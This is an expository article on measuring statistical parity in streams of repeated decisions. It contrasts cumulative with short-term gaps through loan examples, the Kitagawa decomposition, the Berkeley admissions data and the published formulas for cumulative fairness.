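# Cumulative and short-term statistical parity as measures of discrimination in repeated decisions

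## Repeated decisions and two ways to measure statistical parity

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, measures discrimination by comparing how often two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan or a job offer. It holds when the two rates are equal. The usual definition covers one fixed batch of decisions. But lenders, employers and advertising platforms decide on new people all the time, so an auditor has to choose whether to count only the most recent decisions or all of them since the system started. The same lender can satisfy parity under one choice and violate it under the other.

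Suppose a bank receives loan applications every week, and an auditor asks whether it disadvantages women. The bank's sequence of decisions is a *decision stream*, and each week is one *step*, though a step could also be a day or the last thousand applications. Women are the *protected group* and men are the comparison group. A group's *acceptance rate* is the share of its applicants who get the loan, and the *parity gap* is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. The gap is zero at parity, positive when women have the lower acceptance rate, and negative when men do.

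In the first week, 100 men and 50 women apply. The bank approves 60 of the men and 25 of the women, so the acceptance rates are 60% and 50%, and the parity gap is 10 percentage points. *Short-term parity* is parity within a single step, such as one week, and the bank does not achieve it in the first week.

*Cumulative parity* is parity over all decisions from the start of the stream to now. To check it, the auditor pools the weeks: add up all approvals and all applicants for each group, then divide. In the second week the same numbers of people apply, and the bank approves 50 men and 25 women. Both rates are 50%, so the gap for that week is zero. Since the start, though, the bank has approved 110 of 200 men (55%) and 50 of 100 women (50%), which leaves a cumulative gap of 5 points. A third week turns the result around:

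| Week | Approvals, men | Approvals, women | Gap in that week | Gap since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 50 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 5 points |
| 3 | 40 of 100 | 25 of 50 | −10 points | 0 |

An auditor who checks each week separately would object to weeks 1 and 3. One who pools all the weeks so far would object after weeks 1 and 2 but be satisfied after week 3, even though men did worse than women by 10 points that week. The men who lose out in week 3 are different people from the men who did well in week 1. Pooling balances outcomes between the groups over time, but it doesn't compensate any individual applicant.

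In symbols, let the bank approve $a_t$ of $n_t$ men and $b_t$ of $m_t$ women in week $t$. The short-term gap in week $t$ and the cumulative gap after $T$ weeks are

$$g_t = \frac{a_t}{n_t} - \frac{b_t}{m_t}, \qquad G_T = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_T}{n_1 + \dots + n_T} - \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_T}{m_1 + \dots + m_T}.$$

In the table, the cumulative gap is the average of the weekly gaps so far because each group has the same number of applicants every week. If those numbers varied from week to week, the cumulative gap could differ from that average.

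Chance affects both gaps, but it affects the short-term gap much more. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer who has seen six candidates, three from each group, and has hired one from the first group and two from the second. The gap is already a third, but six candidates are too few for parity to have emerged. The bank has the same problem despite its larger numbers. If its true approval rate were 50% for everybody, the gap in a week with 100 men and 50 women would have a standard deviation of almost 9 points, so the 10-point gap of the first week is weak evidence that the true rates differ. Over a year of such weeks, the standard deviation of the cumulative gap falls to about 1.2 points.

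A fair rule can also produce an unfair record by chance. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would treat men and women identically, but it would have a 1 in 64 chance of accepting the first three men and refusing the first three women. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) starts from the problem that the history of decisions can be "arbitrarily biased even for a fair classifier". *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) contrasts fairness as a static property, assessed on a fixed snapshot, with fairness as a property of a sequence. The weekly gap and the cumulative gap both describe the record, but over different periods.

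Neither gap depends on whether the borrowers repay. *Equal opportunity*, by contrast, requires equal acceptance rates among qualified people only (Zhang and Liu, 2020, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*). Suppose that in week 2 there were 50 men and 40 women who would have repaid, and that the bank lent only to such people. The overall acceptance rate is 50% for both men and women, so statistical parity holds, but the bank has accepted all 50 qualified men and only 25 of the 40 qualified women, so equal opportunity does not. Because statistical parity depends only on how favourable decisions are distributed, a lender may meet it by accepting unqualified people, as Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021) point out in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*. However, a bank can compute a parity gap on the day it decides, whereas it never finds out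 whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Where the cumulative measure came from

In 2020, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi's *FABBOO* introduced cumulative fairness for data streams and a learning algorithm that tries to maintain it. One earlier method for streams had corrected discrimination only within the latest chunk of data. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi argued that gaps that look negligible at any single time might accumulate into significant discrimination in the long run, and they proposed counting decisions from the beginning of the stream. Their formula for cumulative statistical parity is the pooled gap above, with a small correction for the first few decisions. The extended 2021 paper with Zhang makes the same argument, and the experiments in both papers favoured the cumulative approach.

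Both papers support the claim about accumulation by citing the US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), which has a chapter on cumulative disadvantage. The Council's panel worried that studies of discrimination nearly always cover one place and one moment. Small effects at hiring, evaluation, promotion and wage setting might each seem unimportant but together produce a large difference. The panel described three ways that disadvantage can accumulate: from parents to children, from one stage to the next within a domain such as schooling or work, and from one domain to another, as when segregated housing limits access to jobs. It also allowed for feedback, in which past discrimination makes future discrimination more likely. For instance, people who expect employers to reject them may invest less in training, and their lower skills may then confirm the employers'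 prejudice.

The stream-learning papers took an example about wages from the panel. According to a 2003 study by Weinberger and Joy, which the panel summarised, the wage gap between Black and white college graduates is small when employers first hire them and grows in the years after college. In the 2020 paper, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi reported only this pattern, but in the 2021 version Iosifidis and colleagues wrote that the gap had grown "as a result of cumulative discrimination effects". The panel had said only that the finding was "at least consistent with a theory of cumulative discrimination" and that there might be other explanations. It described its chapter as "necessarily quite speculative" because very little research had tried to estimate cumulative effects.

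The widening gap may have other explanations. *Emerging from the Pipeline*, a study of five cohorts of University of California graduates, compared the earnings of Black and white degree holders two, four, six and ten years after graduation, with around 30,000 people at each point. The raw gap was sizeable and compounded over time, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences that existed before college. This is evidence against the view that employers produced the widening gap in this population by treating otherwise similar graduates differently. It is only weak evidence against the panel's broader idea, because differences that exist before college may themselves come from earlier discrimination in schools or housing. The panel warned that a regression which controls for such differences takes them as given.

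Borrowing from the panel raises a further difficulty, which would remain even if discrimination explained the whole wage gap. The panel was writing about what happens to the same people, or the same families, over time. It asked for longitudinal data (repeated measurements of each individual) and a credible way to identify when each person had experienced discrimination. A pooled acceptance rate uses neither, since it combines decisions about different applicants, most of whom the bank may see only once.

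The two kinds of accumulation differ in whether small gaps compound. The panel cited work showing that very small biases at each level of an organisation can produce a major bias at the top. Suppose 50% of men and 48% of women advance at each of eight promotions. A woman's chance of reaching the top is then $0.96^8$ of a man's, or about 72%, so a gap of 2 points at each level has become a shortfall of 28%. If the bank instead approves 50% of men and 48% of women every week, the cumulative gap after a hundred weeks is still 2 points, because pooling averages the weekly gaps. The number of missing approvals does grow. With 50 female applicants a week, a gap of 2 points means one fewer approval each week, and a hundred fewer after a hundred weeks.

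In the 2004 chapter, the panel concluded that measures from one point in time and one domain may be insufficient to identify the overall impact of discrimination. This supports looking beyond a single moment, but it offers no particular support for using pooled acceptance rates to do so. The case for cumulative statistical parity therefore has to rest on what the measure can detect in a stream of decisions.

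### Other meanings of "cumulative" and "long-term"

Researchers use the same few words for several different things, and in one instance the very same name.

A year before FABBOO, *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) used "cumulative fairness" to mean fairness measured across rounds of training rather than over time. AdaFair is a boosting algorithm, which means it trains a series of simple classifiers in rounds, gives more weight in each round to the cases that the previous classifier got wrong, and makes the final decision by a weighted vote of them all. After each round, AdaFair also measures how unequally the vote so far treats the two groups, and gives extra weight to misclassified members of the group that does worse. The first version compared error rates. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) extended it to acceptance rates and called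 the result "cumulative statistical parity", the name that the stream papers had given to the pooled gap.

Both formulas subtract one group's acceptance rate from the other's and have an index that counts upwards. But in boosting the index counts training rounds on a fixed dataset, so no new applicants arrive and the group sizes in the denominators never change. Each round also judges the same people again, so someone accepted in round 3 may be rejected by round 10, whereas in a loan stream the decisions of week 3 stay in the total.

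"Long-term fairness" often refers instead to the condition of the groups themselves. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) defines short-term fairness as equal outcomes, or equal performance of the decision model, over a cohort of participants. It defines long-term fairness as equal distributions of features, such as credit scores, across groups at a long-term state of the system. In its example, a bank sets different score thresholds for two groups to make the outcomes fair, but the thresholds may do nothing to narrow the difference in credit scores. The bank could have a parity gap of zero every week and a cumulative gap of zero after ten years without achieving long-term fairness. Conversely, the scores may converge while the cumulative gap persists because of early refusals.

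*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) uses a closely related notion, in which the goal is for the same proportion of each group to be qualified once the system reaches equilibrium. In that setting, short-term fairness constraints do not necessarily promote long-term equity. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a decision-maker whose selections change the population, and find that simple investment policies can eliminate long-term disparities with little loss of utility. All three works study how decisions affect people over the long term, whereas cumulative parity tallies the decisions themselves. The two are connected wherever a refusal today affects who applies next year and with what record.

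Even the term "short-term" is ambiguous. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, a cohort could be one week's applicants or everyone who has ever applied, so cumulative parity might count as short-term. *Energy Shields for Fairness* clearly uses the term this way, contrasting fairness in expectation with the unfairness that arises "in the short term" from the cumulative history of decisions.

In their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) use "long-term fairness" as an umbrella term that includes cumulative group fairness. They note that authors often use "temporal", "sequential", "dynamic" and "non-static" interchangeably with "long-term fairness", though the words cover different aspects. They also say that the tensions between fairness at each time step and fairness "cumulatively at the final step" need more investigation.

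## The arithmetic of when step-by-step and cumulative parity disagree

A bank can accept two groups at identical rates in every step and still build up an enormous cumulative gap. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give an extreme example with blue and red loan applicants, where red is the protected group:

| Step | Blue approvals | Red approvals | Gap |
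|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both steps | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 99/101, or 98 points |

The bank refuses everybody in step 1 and approves everybody in step 2, so colour makes no difference within either step. But almost all the red applicants came in step 1 and almost all the blue ones in step 2, so over both steps the bank approves almost all the blue applicants and almost none of the red ones. Xu and colleagues, on a conference poster, criticise earlier measures for implying that fairness at every step guarantees fairness in the long run.

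No measure built only from the step gaps can detect this pattern. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates machine-learning systems to look for unfairness that develops over time, offers one such measure. It subtracts the unfairness in the first step from the average unfairness over all steps. The loan example scores zero when unfairness is measured by statistical parity.

### Splitting the cumulative gap in two

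The disagreement has an exact formula. Go back to the bank with male and female applicants, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the men's and women's acceptance rates in week $t$, so that the weekly gap is $g_t = p_t - q_t$. Let $u_t$ be the share of all the men's applications so far that arrived in week $t$, and $v_t$ the same share for women. A group's pooled acceptance rate is the average of its weekly rates, weighted by these shares. The cumulative gap is therefore

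$$G_T = \sum_t u_t p_t - \sum_t v_t q_t = \sum_t \frac{u_t + v_t}{2}\, g_t \;+\; \sum_t (u_t - v_t)\,\frac{p_t + q_t}{2}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equality. The sum containing $g_t$ averages the within-week gaps. The other sum is the *composition effect*, which is positive when men's applications are concentrated in weeks with high acceptance rates. In the loan example every $g_t$ is zero, so the composition effect accounts for the whole cumulative gap of 99/101.

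The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different ages, and how much from different death rates at the same age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the decomposition is a special case of the regression method economists use to analyse wage gaps. Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions in each category, so an auditor could apply it without seeing any individual's file.

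Fairness researchers already use the same formula for other purposes. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes a measure called the "unexplained difference". It subtracts from the overall gap between, say, natives and immigrants the part due to their different levels of education, and counts only the rest as discrimination. If the week of application is used instead of the level of education, the part subtracted is the composition effect.

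If men and women spread their applications over the weeks in the same way, then $u_t = v_t$ and the composition effect vanishes. The cumulative gap is then a weighted average of the weekly gaps, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The groups can differ in size. For example, a bank with 100 male and 50 female applicants every week satisfies the condition.

The composition effect also vanishes if the average of the two acceptance rates is the same every week, even if men and women apply at different times. A composition effect therefore requires both a difference in timing and a change in acceptance rates. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives two reasons why acceptance rates change in practice: the operator may retrain the classifier on the data it has collected, and the classifier's decisions may alter the population it classifies.

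In a less extreme case, the bank might approve 60% of all applicants in the first half of the year and 40% in the second half, after interest rates have risen. Two thirds of the men apply in the first half, but only one third of the women do. The men's approval rate for the year is 53.3% and the women's is 46.7%, a cumulative gap of 6.7 points even though the gap is zero in every week.

The composition effect can't be larger than the share of women who would have to apply in a different week for their timing to match the men's, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest weekly acceptance rates (averaged over the two groups). In the example, this limit is one third of 20 points, or 6.7 points, and the effect reaches it. If the bank's acceptance rate had varied by only 3 points, the same difference in timing could have produced a gap of at most 1 point.

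This is not the only possible split. The formula above weights the men's timing and the women's equally, but an auditor could use either one alone. A second version of Xu and colleagues' example shows how much this choice can matter, although they intended it as an argument against measures that weight people unequally by date. The bank still approves one red applicant, who is now one of the 100 in step 1, and refuses the only red applicant in step 2. The cumulative gap is still 99/101, but the step gaps are now −1 point and 100 points.

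With equal weights, the within-step part is 49.5 points and the composition effect is 48.5. With the red group's timing, the within-step part is zero, because the red applicants would still have received exactly one loan at the blue group's acceptance rates. With the blue group's timing, it is 99 points, because the blue applicants would have received almost nothing at the red group's rates. The result varies this much because the red group's acceptance rate in step 2 depends on one person. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of such a decomposition.

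### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that the paradox is mathematically impossible if the two groups' rates are averaged with the same weights. The composition effect vanishes under the same condition.

The best-known case concerns departments rather than weeks. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in.

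Bickel and colleagues then looked for the departments responsible. Only four of the 85 that they could test had a statistically significant bias against women, and together these four admitted 26 fewer women than expected. Six were biased against men and together admitted 64 fewer men than expected. The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English, but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women separately for each department and added up the results, Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected.

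Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
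| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Kitagawa's formula splits the overall gap of about 14 points into a composition effect of nearly 18 points against women and a within-department gap of 3.5 points in their favour. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The size of the within-department gap here also depends on the weights. It is almost exactly zero if departments are weighted by where women applied, and 7 points in women's favour if they are weighted by where men applied. None of these choices leaves women at a disadvantage within departments, so the main conclusion holds for these six departments.

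Even after the composition effect is removed, an average can hide opposite biases that cancel out. Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants, and social warfare admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Both treat the sexes equally, yet the overall rates are 45% for men and 38% for women. In another version, machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, while social warfare admits 200 women and no men. Each department is now grossly biased, the first against women and the second against men. The overall rates are the same as before, because the shortfall of 50 women in machismatics cancels the excess of 50 in social warfare. Only the separate figures for each department distinguish the two versions. Likewise, only the separate weekly figures would reveal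 that a bank favoured men in January and women in February.

How to divide the record into steps is a choice. A weekly acceptance rate pools seven days, so it may contain a composition effect of its own. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) considers whether someone could deliberately cut a pair of long data streams into two parts that each reverse the overall conclusion. This is easy in principle, and the paper suggests that it might be an effective, if not very legitimate, strategy in litigation, although the reversed results may not be statistically significant. An auditor who has to use whole calendar weeks has much less freedom to do this than one who can sort applicants into arbitrary subsets, but the risk is still a good reason to fix the steps before looking at the results.

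### Does a composition effect show unequal treatment?

One objection to the cumulative gap is that a composition effect reflects when people applied rather than how the bank treated them. In the interest-rate example, a man and a woman who applied in the same week had the same chance of a loan, but a larger share of the women happened to apply when loans were harder to get.

The Berkeley case seems to support the objection. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees were "quite fair on the whole" and that the overall gap apparently came from earlier screening in the educational system. Departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which women had less often studied. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) describes the case using *conditional* statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who share a relevant characteristic,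 such as the department they applied to. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that this measure may be more appropriate when there is a known confounding variable. An auditor who accepts the objection would treat the application date as the confounding variable and look only at gaps within each week.

But equal treatment within each category can still be discriminatory. Žliobaitė discusses redlining, in which banks refused loans to everyone in certain neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white. A bank could do the same thing with time if it learned that women's applications peaked in March and tightened its rules every March. Men and women would be approved at the same rate in every week, so controlling for the week would hide the discrimination.

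Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call the general problem *included-variable bias*, which occurs when controlling for factors that are not relevant to the decision distorts an estimate of discrimination. Leaving out a relevant factor also distorts the estimate. Whether the week is relevant depends on why acceptance rates changed. It is relevant if the bank was short of funds, which has nothing to do with sex, but not if the bank tightened a rule because of who was applying.

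The reason men and women applied at different times also matters. The bank may have advertised to men in the lenient months, or its earlier refusals may have discouraged women from reapplying (an example of feedback). *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) uses the term *resolving variable* for a characteristic through which group membership may legitimately influence a decision. Department choice at Berkeley could be one, but its legitimacy has to be argued for. The paper proves that even when the resolving variables are specified, no criterion based only on the observed statistics can determine in general whether certain optimal predictors discriminate in ways those variables don't justify. *Fair Enough?* (2023) likewise treats conditional measures as appropriate only if the intervening variable is assumed to be legitimate.

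The objection is weaker for a bank than for Berkeley. Berkeley's departments made their decisions separately, so no single committee produced the overall gap. A bank itself chooses to be lenient in one week and strict in another, so it is easier to hold responsible for the overall pattern, although it may have had good reasons for each change.

 

Xu and colleagues describe their two-step example as showing biased decisions by the bank, and add a scenario in which the refusals in step 1 mostly discouraged the red group. The counts fit that scenario, but they fit equally well if the bank had no money to lend in step 1. A composition effect is a real difference in what the two groups received, and it gives an auditor a reason to ask about the timing. But it is weak evidence of unequal treatment until the timing is explained.

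### What accumulates when a small gap persists

Whether small gaps add up to significant discrimination, as Iosifidis and colleagues argued, depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every week, and the bank accepts 50% of the men and 46% of the women. The expected results are:

| Weeks | Cumulative gap | Missing approvals for women | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 4 | 0.57 |
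| 12 | 4 points | 48 | 1.96 |
| 25 | 4 points | 100 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 4 points | 400 | 5.67 |

The *z-score* is the gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the fluctuations that chance produces. After $k$ weeks it is

$$z_k = \frac{0.04}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.46 \times 0.54}{100k}}} \approx 0.57\sqrt{k}.$$

By convention, a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a score that extreme only about 5% of the time.

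As with the earlier 2-point gap, the number of missing approvals grows over time while the gap in approval rates stays the same. The statistical evidence also grows, but only in proportion to the square root of time. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to 5 points would accept this bank's underlying 4-point gap, whether the decisions covered one week or 100 weeks.

A longer record does allow a stricter tolerance. With 100 applicants per group each week, a bank that accepts both groups at a true rate of 50% will show a gap of more than 14 points, in one direction or the other, about one week in 20. An auditor who wants no more false alarms than that has to tolerate weekly gaps of up to 14 points. The biased bank would exceed that tolerance in only about 9% of weeks, compared with 5% for a fair bank, so its 4-point gap would be very hard to detect from weekly data. After 100 weeks of pooled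 data, the corresponding tolerance is 1.4 points, which makes the 4-point gap easy to detect.

The extra power comes from the number of decisions, however, and an auditor can use them all without pooling. Averaging the 100 weekly gaps in this example would give the same 4 points with the same z-score. An average with the same weights for both groups also has no composition effect. Bickel and colleagues did something similar when they added up the differences between the actual and expected numbers of women in each department.

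They also combined years to detect small biases in individual departments, some of which had so few female applicants that a single year's evidence was "really worthless". One department admitted 40 fewer women than expected over five years, a shortfall of 7%, or eight women a year. There was about a 2% probability that chance would produce so unlikely a result in at least one of the 94 departments examined.

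A perfectly fair bank that faces a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of failing at least one in a year. Repeatedly testing the cumulative gap also raises the chance of a false alarm. The same problem arises when many departments are tested at once. Bickel and colleagues examined 1973 results for 85 departments. Considered alone, the result for the department most biased against women had a probability of 69 in 100,000 by chance, but the probability of finding at least one such result among the 85 was 57 in 1,000.

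Žliobaitė cautions that statistical significance is not the same as importance. With two million decisions per group, an advertising platform could find a gap of a tenth of a percentage point significant. A result may also fail to reach significance only because the sample was too small.

### How a long record hides a new gap

The same averaging that reveals a small, persistent gap can hide a large, recent one. Suppose the bank has decided on 10,000 men and 10,000 women and approved 50% of each. It then installs a new model that still approves 50% of men but only 30% of women:

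| Decisions per group since the change | Gap since the change | Cumulative gap | Missing approvals for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 0.2 points | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 1.8 points | 200 |
| 3,333 | 20 points | 5 points | 667 |

After 1,000 more decisions per group, the women's pooled rate is 5,300 out of 11,000, or 48.2%, against 50% for the men. An auditor with a 5-point tolerance for the cumulative gap would not object until women had received 667 fewer positive decisions than men.

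A significance test would detect the change sooner than a fixed tolerance, but the long record delays detection here too. After 100 decisions per group, the expected z-score is 2.9 for the recent decisions alone and 0.3 for the whole record. It reaches the conventional threshold of 1.96 after about 45 decisions per group for the recent decisions, and after about 720 for the whole record. This comparison somewhat favors the short-term check, since an auditor usually won't know when the change happened, and a window that includes some earlier decisions will show a smaller gap.

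The delay grows with the age of the system. If a bank has made $N$ decisions per group at parity and then develops a gap $g$, the cumulative gap after $k$ further decisions per group is $gk/(N+k)$. It stays within a tolerance $\tau$ until

$$k = \frac{N\tau}{g - \tau}.$$

With a gap of 20 points and a tolerance of 5, $k$ is a third of $N$. A bank with 100,000 past decisions per group could therefore make another 33,333 per group before exceeding the tolerance. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a related weakness of guarantees over a fixed period, which is that an algorithm can behave fairly until the period ends and then discriminate.

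The Berkeley data contain a milder example of a change over time. The university admitted 24 more women in 1969 than expected from each department's admission rate, 4 fewer in 1970, 25 more in 1971, 7 more in 1972 and 60 more in 1973. Only the 1973 figure was statistically significant. The five-year total, a surplus of 112 women, does not show that more than half of the surplus came from the final year. Bickel and colleagues acknowledged that combining the years for each department "hides the kind of change" that yearly figures reveal.

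An earlier imbalance in the other direction can completely hide a new gap. Suppose the bank had approved 52% of women and 50% of men in its first 10,000 decisions per group, and then the women's rate fell to 30% while the men's stayed at 50%. After 1,000 more decisions per group, it would have approved 5,500 women and 5,500 men. The cumulative gap would be zero even though the bank was now refusing 70% of women and 50% of men, and this would be true whether or not the earlier imbalance called for compensation.

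## How cumulative parity measures are defined and normalised

The details of a cumulative parity measure affect how much old decisions can hide a new gap. Its designer must choose what to divide by, whether to divide before or after summing over the steps, how much of the past to include, and when to evaluate the result. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same record of decisions can show a gap against women, a gap against men, or no gap.

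### The published formula and its correction constant

Iosifidis and colleagues define cumulative statistical parity as the pooled gap with a constant $l$ added to each denominator. If $A$ of $N$ men and $B$ of $M$ women have received loans since the start of the stream, it is

$$\frac{A}{N+l} - \frac{B}{M+l}.$$

The four totals are running counters. When a woman applies, the program adds 1 to $M$, and if the bank accepts her, it also adds 1 to $B$. The program never has to look up an earlier application, which suits data streams, where old records are usually unavailable. The totals include each decision as the model originally made it, even if the bank has since retrained the model. To measure equal opportunity over time, the program counts only people who turned out to be qualified.

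The constant prevents a division by zero before the first man or the first woman has applied, but it creates a false gap when the groups differ in size. Suppose the bank has accepted 45 of 90 men and 5 of 10 women, so both rates are 50%. With $l = 1$ the formula gives

$$\frac{45}{91} - \frac{5}{11} \approx 0.495 - 0.455 = 0.04,$$

or 4 points against women. An extra 1 in the denominator lowers a rate based on 10 people much more than a rate based on 90. If both groups have the same acceptance rate $r$, the false gap is

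$$\frac{r\,l\,(N-M)}{(N+l)(M+l)},$$

which always makes the smaller group look worse off. It shrinks as people apply. With 900 men and 100 women it is 0.4 points.

Whether the false gap is negligible depends on the tolerance. In their main experiments, Iosifidis and colleagues tolerated a gap of only 0.0001. With $l = 1$, nine male applicants for every woman and a 50% acceptance rate, the false gap stays above 0.0001 until about 4,400 women have applied.

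*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using the same four counters without $l$ and setting the gap to zero while one of the groups has no applicants. A gap of zero may then mean that there is nothing to compare yet. An auditor who prefers a smoothed formula could avoid it by adding $l$ times the overall acceptance rate to each numerator. In the example, both rates are then exactly 50% (45.5/91 and 5.5/11).

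### How many acceptances are missing

Iosifidis and colleagues also calculate how many more women the bank would have had to accept to reach parity. They write this number as $n_t$, but since $n_t$ already stands for the men who apply in week $t$, call it $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = M \cdot \frac{A}{N} - B.$$

The first term is the number of women who would have received loans at the men's acceptance rate. After the first week of the original example, the bank had approved 60 of 100 men and 25 of 50 women, so $\Delta = 50 \times 0.6 - 25 = 5$. A negative $\Delta$ would mean that women had the higher acceptance rate.

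The five acceptances have to come from the 25 women the bank has already refused. If it accepts five new women instead, the women's acceptance rate becomes 30/55, or 54.5%, still below 60%. The bank would need to accept the next 13 women to reach 60%, assuming no men applied in the meantime. In general, the number of new acceptances needed is $\Delta$ divided by the men's refusal rate, here 5/0.4 = 12.5, rounded up.

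The formula also assumes that the bank can make extra loans. If it could make only the 85 loans it made that week, parity would mean an acceptance rate of 56.7% for both groups, and the bank would have to move three or four loans from men to women. The shortfall of 277 women at Berkeley is likewise calculated with the total number of admissions held fixed.

The published formula for the deficit omits $l$. It correctly gives a deficit of zero for the bank that accepted 45 of 90 men and 5 of 10 women, although the parity formula with $l = 1$ gives a gap of 4 points.

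### Dividing after or before adding up the steps

The pooled gap is calculated by totalling acceptances and applicants over time, then dividing acceptances by applicants. Xu and colleagues call this *ratio after aggregation*, and contrast it with *ratio before aggregation*, which means computing a rate or gap at each step and then adding or averaging the results.

Their own measure, the *Long-term Benefit Rate*, divides after adding up. For a group $g$, let $S_{g,t}$ be the number of acceptances at step $t$ (the "supply") and $D_{g,t}$ the number of applicants (the "demand"). The rate is

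$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t S_{g,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{g,t}\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later steps less weight. The bias is the highest rate of any group minus the lowest. This works for any number of groups, but it doesn't show which group is behind. Over a fixed number of steps with $\gamma = 1$, and with actual counts in place of expected ones, the bias for two groups is the size of the pooled gap.

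Supply and demand can also be other quantities. In a simulated epidemic, Xu and colleagues divide the vaccinations given to each group by its new infections.

The Long-term Benefit Rate uses expected values, so it describes a decision policy rather than one particular record. It averages over the possible futures before dividing. Suppose a policy is equally likely to lead to a year in which one woman applies and the bank accepts her, and a year in which 99 women apply and the bank refuses them all. The average of the two acceptance rates is 50%. But the expected number of women accepted is 0.5 and the expected number who apply is 50, so the Long-term Benefit Rate is 1%.

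Xu and colleagues place three earlier measures in the ratio-before-aggregation class:

- Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, square the gap in acceptance rates at each step and add the squares over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. They call the result for one step the "disparity". The "distortion" is the amount by which the expected total exceeds what the designer allows.
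- Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, compare the total discounted reward that each group can expect. They call it *return parity* when the totals are approximately equal. The reward could be users' satisfaction with recommendations, for example. If it is the group's acceptance rate at each step, the difference between the totals is the discounted sum of the step gaps, $\sum_t \gamma^t g_t$.
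- Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, had already proposed a similar condition under the name of demographic parity. In their loan example, the reward is 1 when the bank offers a loan and 0 when it doesn't. They multiply the discounted total by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average.

Squaring prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps extra weight. One gap of 10 percentage points contributes 0.01, as much as four gaps of 5 percentage points.

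The three measures also have different scales. Suppose the gap is 0.04 (4 percentage points) at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum of the gaps is 4, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.04 again. The sum of squares is 0.16 after 100 steps and keeps growing. A tolerance for a sum is therefore meaningful only for a given discount factor or number of steps.

Whether any policy can satisfy the condition depends on the reward. Wen and colleagues prove that if the reward is a loan offer, the bank can always achieve parity by approving everyone with the same probability. With other rewards, parity may be impossible. In an example from Chi and colleagues, one group starts in a situation with a constant reward and the other starts in a situation with no reward. If nobody can move between the two situations, no policy can close the gap.

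Some measures don't divide by the number of applicants. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bank whose fairness score depends on the difference between the *numbers* of loans to two groups. If 200 men and 100 women apply, 50 loans each would give a perfect score, although the acceptance rates would be 25% and 50%. The running example in *Fairness Shields* is a company in a bilingual country that wants a balanced customer service team. The company limits the difference between the numbers of speakers of each language to 10% of the team. This limit suits a company that cares about the final team, but it doesn't measure how the company treated applicants.

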